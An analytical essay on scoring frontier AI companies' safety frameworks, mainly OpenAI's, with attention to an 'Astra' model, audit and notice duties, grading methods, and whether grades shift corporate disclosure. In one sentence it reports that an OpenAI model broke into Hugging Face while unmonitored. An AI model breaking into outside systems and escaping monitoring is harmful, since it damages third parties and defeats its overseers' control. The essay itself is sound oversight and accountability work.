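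It is unclear when the duty to halt began. OpenAI mentions in its legal framework that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. If it did so with Astra, the duty began in early August, unless the company had already specified the necessary safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. That may have been full compliance, but two careful graders could disagree. Clarity therefore gets three out of five, or 60%.

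Comprehensiveness gets 50%. OpenAI describes some thresholds in useful detail. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. But the company doesn't give the test scores that would indicate a model has reached a threshold, and it warns readers not to treat its list of example safeguards as definitive.

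Rationales also get 50%. OpenAI explains that it tracks nuclear risks less closely partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But it removed persuasion without saying which of its five criteria that risk failed to meet.

Revisions score lowest. The change log explains the main changes but doesn't quote the old wording, which earns 50%. The other two items get 0% because OpenAI hasn't promised to archive old versions and the legal framework allows it to publish a material change up to 30 days late, so the text averages 17%. Practice does better, with 50% on each of the three items, because OpenAI published version 2 on its stated date and the forum post linked to both the old and new texts. Counting text and practice equally gives 33% for revisions, which raises the whole criterion from 44% to 48%.

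SaferAI's 2025 mark for assessment results is 75%, which still seems about right. The promise covers the reasoning behind a release as well as the scores, which is more than many companies offer. But the framework doesn't define "major", and it lets OpenAI redact or summarize "where necessary" without marking the gaps. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Moving that sentence into the framework would be an easy improvement.

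In Reed and colleagues' review, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met an average of 46% of the checklist items for two tests. Averaging this measure of practice with the 75% lowers the mark to about 60%. The 46% figure dates from 2025, so a grader should replace it by applying the same checklist to the Astra report.

### Review, notice and audit

For outside review, OpenAI says it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model, but only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent opinions on the evidence it receives. New tests and a review of the evidence would together earn 90%. Because OpenAI decides whether either takes place, the promise is closer to "may" than to "will", so it earns a quarter of that mark, or about 23%.

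OpenAI has done more than it promised. The Future of Life Institute credits it with using various external testers. If they ran new tests before release, OpenAI's practice earns 80%, reduced to 60% because it chose the testers. Combined with the mark for the text, that gives 41%. This result is provisional, since the mark for practice would be only 20% if OpenAI could block the testers' reports. OpenAI based its August finding about Astra partly on "expert assessments", but didn't say in the announcement whether the experts were outsiders. It has since brought in four embedded assessors, but their work has barely begun and earns no marks yet.

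Notice to governments gets about 8%, the average of three marks. The company promises only to report incidents by the deadlines the law already sets, which earns 25%. It doesn't promise to tell officials that a model has reached a threshold or that the company has broken its framework, so those two items get 0% each.

Here too, OpenAI has done better in practice. It announced the August finding the day after reaching it. The announcement was fast and specific but not addressed to any office with the power to act, so a provisional 75% seems fair. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed six incidents and began introducing a new internal reporting process. It is unclear whether officials had heard about the incidents in time, so this earns 25%. Nothing is known about notices of departures, so that item scores zero. Practice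 therefore averages 33%, and the combined mark is 21%.

OpenAI should get no credit for an audit, though an inattentive grader could easily give it some. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to plan fixes for any failures to follow it that the company identifies under the European code. This resembles an annual adherence audit, but the company carries it out itself. Outside audits of OpenAI's information security don't count either. The company has also agreed to hire an auditor under the White House accord, but it gets no credit for that until it names the firm and publishes the scope.

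An audit could settle the question about Astra. Meeting records would show when the company specified its Critical safeguards, and training logs would show what was running before then.

### Why practice changes the grade so little

The two averages are only 4 points apart, but practice raises three marks, lowers one and leaves one at zero. OpenAI has often involved outsiders and announced bad news without a written duty to do so. But it has also published less detail than its promise might lead readers to expect.

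The grade based on text measures what OpenAI would have to change publicly before it could stop following its commitments. The grade that includes practice is a better guide to what outsiders are likely to learn this year, though a new manager could quickly end an unwritten practice. Practice also includes things nobody could learn from a policy. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

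Weighting the five marks equally is a choice that affects the grade. If the audit counts double, the text grade falls from 30% to 25%, and the grade with practice falls from 34% to 28%. If the grader multiplies the marks instead of averaging them, both grades are zero. That seems too harsh, because it would treat OpenAI the same as a company that published nothing. A reasonable alternative is to report the average with the lowest mark, as in "30%, with no audit of adherence."

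Because the weights are equal, OpenAI could raise its text grade most by adding an audit promise. A promise marked at 60% would add 12 points, while raising the mark for published results from 75% to 100% would add only 5.

### Survey, Delphi study or audit

Alaga and colleagues recommend surveying external researchers because this method is highly independent. A company can't stop people from reading and grading its framework. Surveys suit questions on which informed people reasonably differ, such as whether a rationale is convincing.

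Even a large survey is imprecise. If 20 experts grade a framework and their marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average is about 7 points either way, too wide to separate two companies a point or two apart. Alaga and colleagues also worry that grading takes so much judgment that few people could do it credibly, so 20 qualified experts may be hard to find.

Adding graders doesn't help if many of them make the same error. Suppose 8 of the 20 graders mistake OpenAI's yearly internal assessment for an outside audit and give it 50%, while the other 12 give it 0%. The average is 20%, which none of them chose and the evidence doesn't support.

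A Delphi study would probably correct this, because the experts explain their marks and discuss them before grading again. Someone would point out who carries out the assessment, and the average should fall to 0%. But a confident expert can also persuade the others of something false. Publishing the marks from both rounds would let readers see how much the marks changed after the discussion and which reasons changed them.

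Discussion is less useful when graders agree on the facts but value them differently. If half the experts care most about published results and the other half about audits, a workshop might produce compromise weights that neither group supports. Publishing the grade under both sets of weights would be more informative.

Of the three methods, only an audit can establish whether OpenAI followed its duty to halt. But an audit needs the company's permission, and a company that expects a bad result may refuse. A table that mixes audit grades for willing companies with survey grades for the rest doesn't compare them on the same basis. The grader can avoid this by using a Delphi study to grade every company's public documents and reporting any audit findings in a separate column.

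### When graders or rubrics disagree

A disagreement over how to read one sentence can change a whole grade. If a second grader read OpenAI's promise of outside testing as a firm "will", the mark for that promise would be 90% instead of 23%, and the text grade would rise from 30% to 43.5%, even though the two graders agreed on every fact. They should publish both totals and quote the sentence they read differently, so the company knows what to rewrite.

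Yes-or-no questions produce fewer disputes, but the agreement rate can look better than it is because scorers sometimes agree by chance. The two scorers in Wan and colleagues' transparency index agreed 89.4% of the time. The average company initially met about 31 of the 100 indicators, and two people who each ticked 31% of the boxes at random would still agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The scorers therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over chance, which is good, but they still disagreed on about one in ten scores.

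Rubrics can also disagree because they measure different things. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. AI Lab Watch also graded things outside the framework, so Google DeepMind's two scores of 20% could reflect quite different strengths and aren't evidence that the graders agreed about the company.

Meta's 16-point gap is more informative. Its written framework scored about as well as Google DeepMind's on SaferAI's scale, but Meta did much worse once a grader counted other evidence. Averaging the two scores to 13% would hide that difference. It would be better to tell readers that Meta's written framework scores relatively well and let them decide how much weight to give that.

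Marks can also disagree because of when the evidence was published or the rules for interpreting it. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, recorded that OpenAI had no policy for notifying governments. OpenAI had published its legal framework on 28 May, with a promise to report incidents on time. The panel may have missed the document, or it may have decided that a promise to obey the law isn't a policy. Graders can usually resolve such a conflict by comparing the documents, dates and wording behind each mark before concluding that one of the rubrics is wrong.

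### Do grades change what companies disclose?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also expect detailed marks to help, because a company can see which criteria it failed and copy a competitor that passed. They published suggestions for improvement for each company on each criterion (780 pairs in all), so a company can't claim it didn't know what graders wanted.

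The AI Safety Index appears to support this. Between its first edition, in December 2024, and its summer 2025 edition, Anthropic's overall grade rose from a C to a C+, OpenAI's from a D+ to a C, and Meta's from an F to a D. But the institute changes its indicators between editions. Stelling and colleagues describe a version with 33 indicators, and the summer 2026 version has 37. Grades could rise because companies disclosed more, because the questions changed, or because a reviewer became more lenient.

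Even a real improvement may have a cause other than the grade. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, so California and the European Union deserve most of the credit for its promise to publish a change log. The August 2026 disclosures about training and monitoring followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the Astra test results. To claim credit for either change, a grader would need evidence that the company was responding to its grade.

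The transparency index offers more direct evidence. Companies' scores rose after they saw their initial marks, partly because they disclosed more, but a much smaller share of companies agreed to submit a report than in the previous edition. Grading may lead participating companies to disclose more but deter others from taking part.

Grades have also failed to stop companies from weakening their commitments. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and four leading companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. They might have gone further without grades, but there is no evidence of this in the record.

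A company can also raise its mark without becoming more open. Any of the 12 companies SaferAI graded could gain points for non-interference by adding one sentence about evaluators' freedom to publish, even if it never invited an evaluator. Marking practice separately would reveal this, because only the mark for the text would rise.

Graders could test their own influence with an experiment. Before the next edition of a rubric like SaferAI's, they could randomly choose half of the 780 company-criterion pairs, send the companies detailed suggestions for those, and withhold suggestions for the rest for a year. If companies improved on 20% of the pairs with suggestions and 10% of the others, the gap would be about four times its standard error, assuming the pairs were independent. The real uncertainty would be larger, because a company that rewrites its framework changes many marks at once. This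 experiment would measure only the effect of detailed feedback. To measure the effect of public shame, graders would have to keep some companies' grades private for a year, and readers who want to know which companies are safe might reasonably object.
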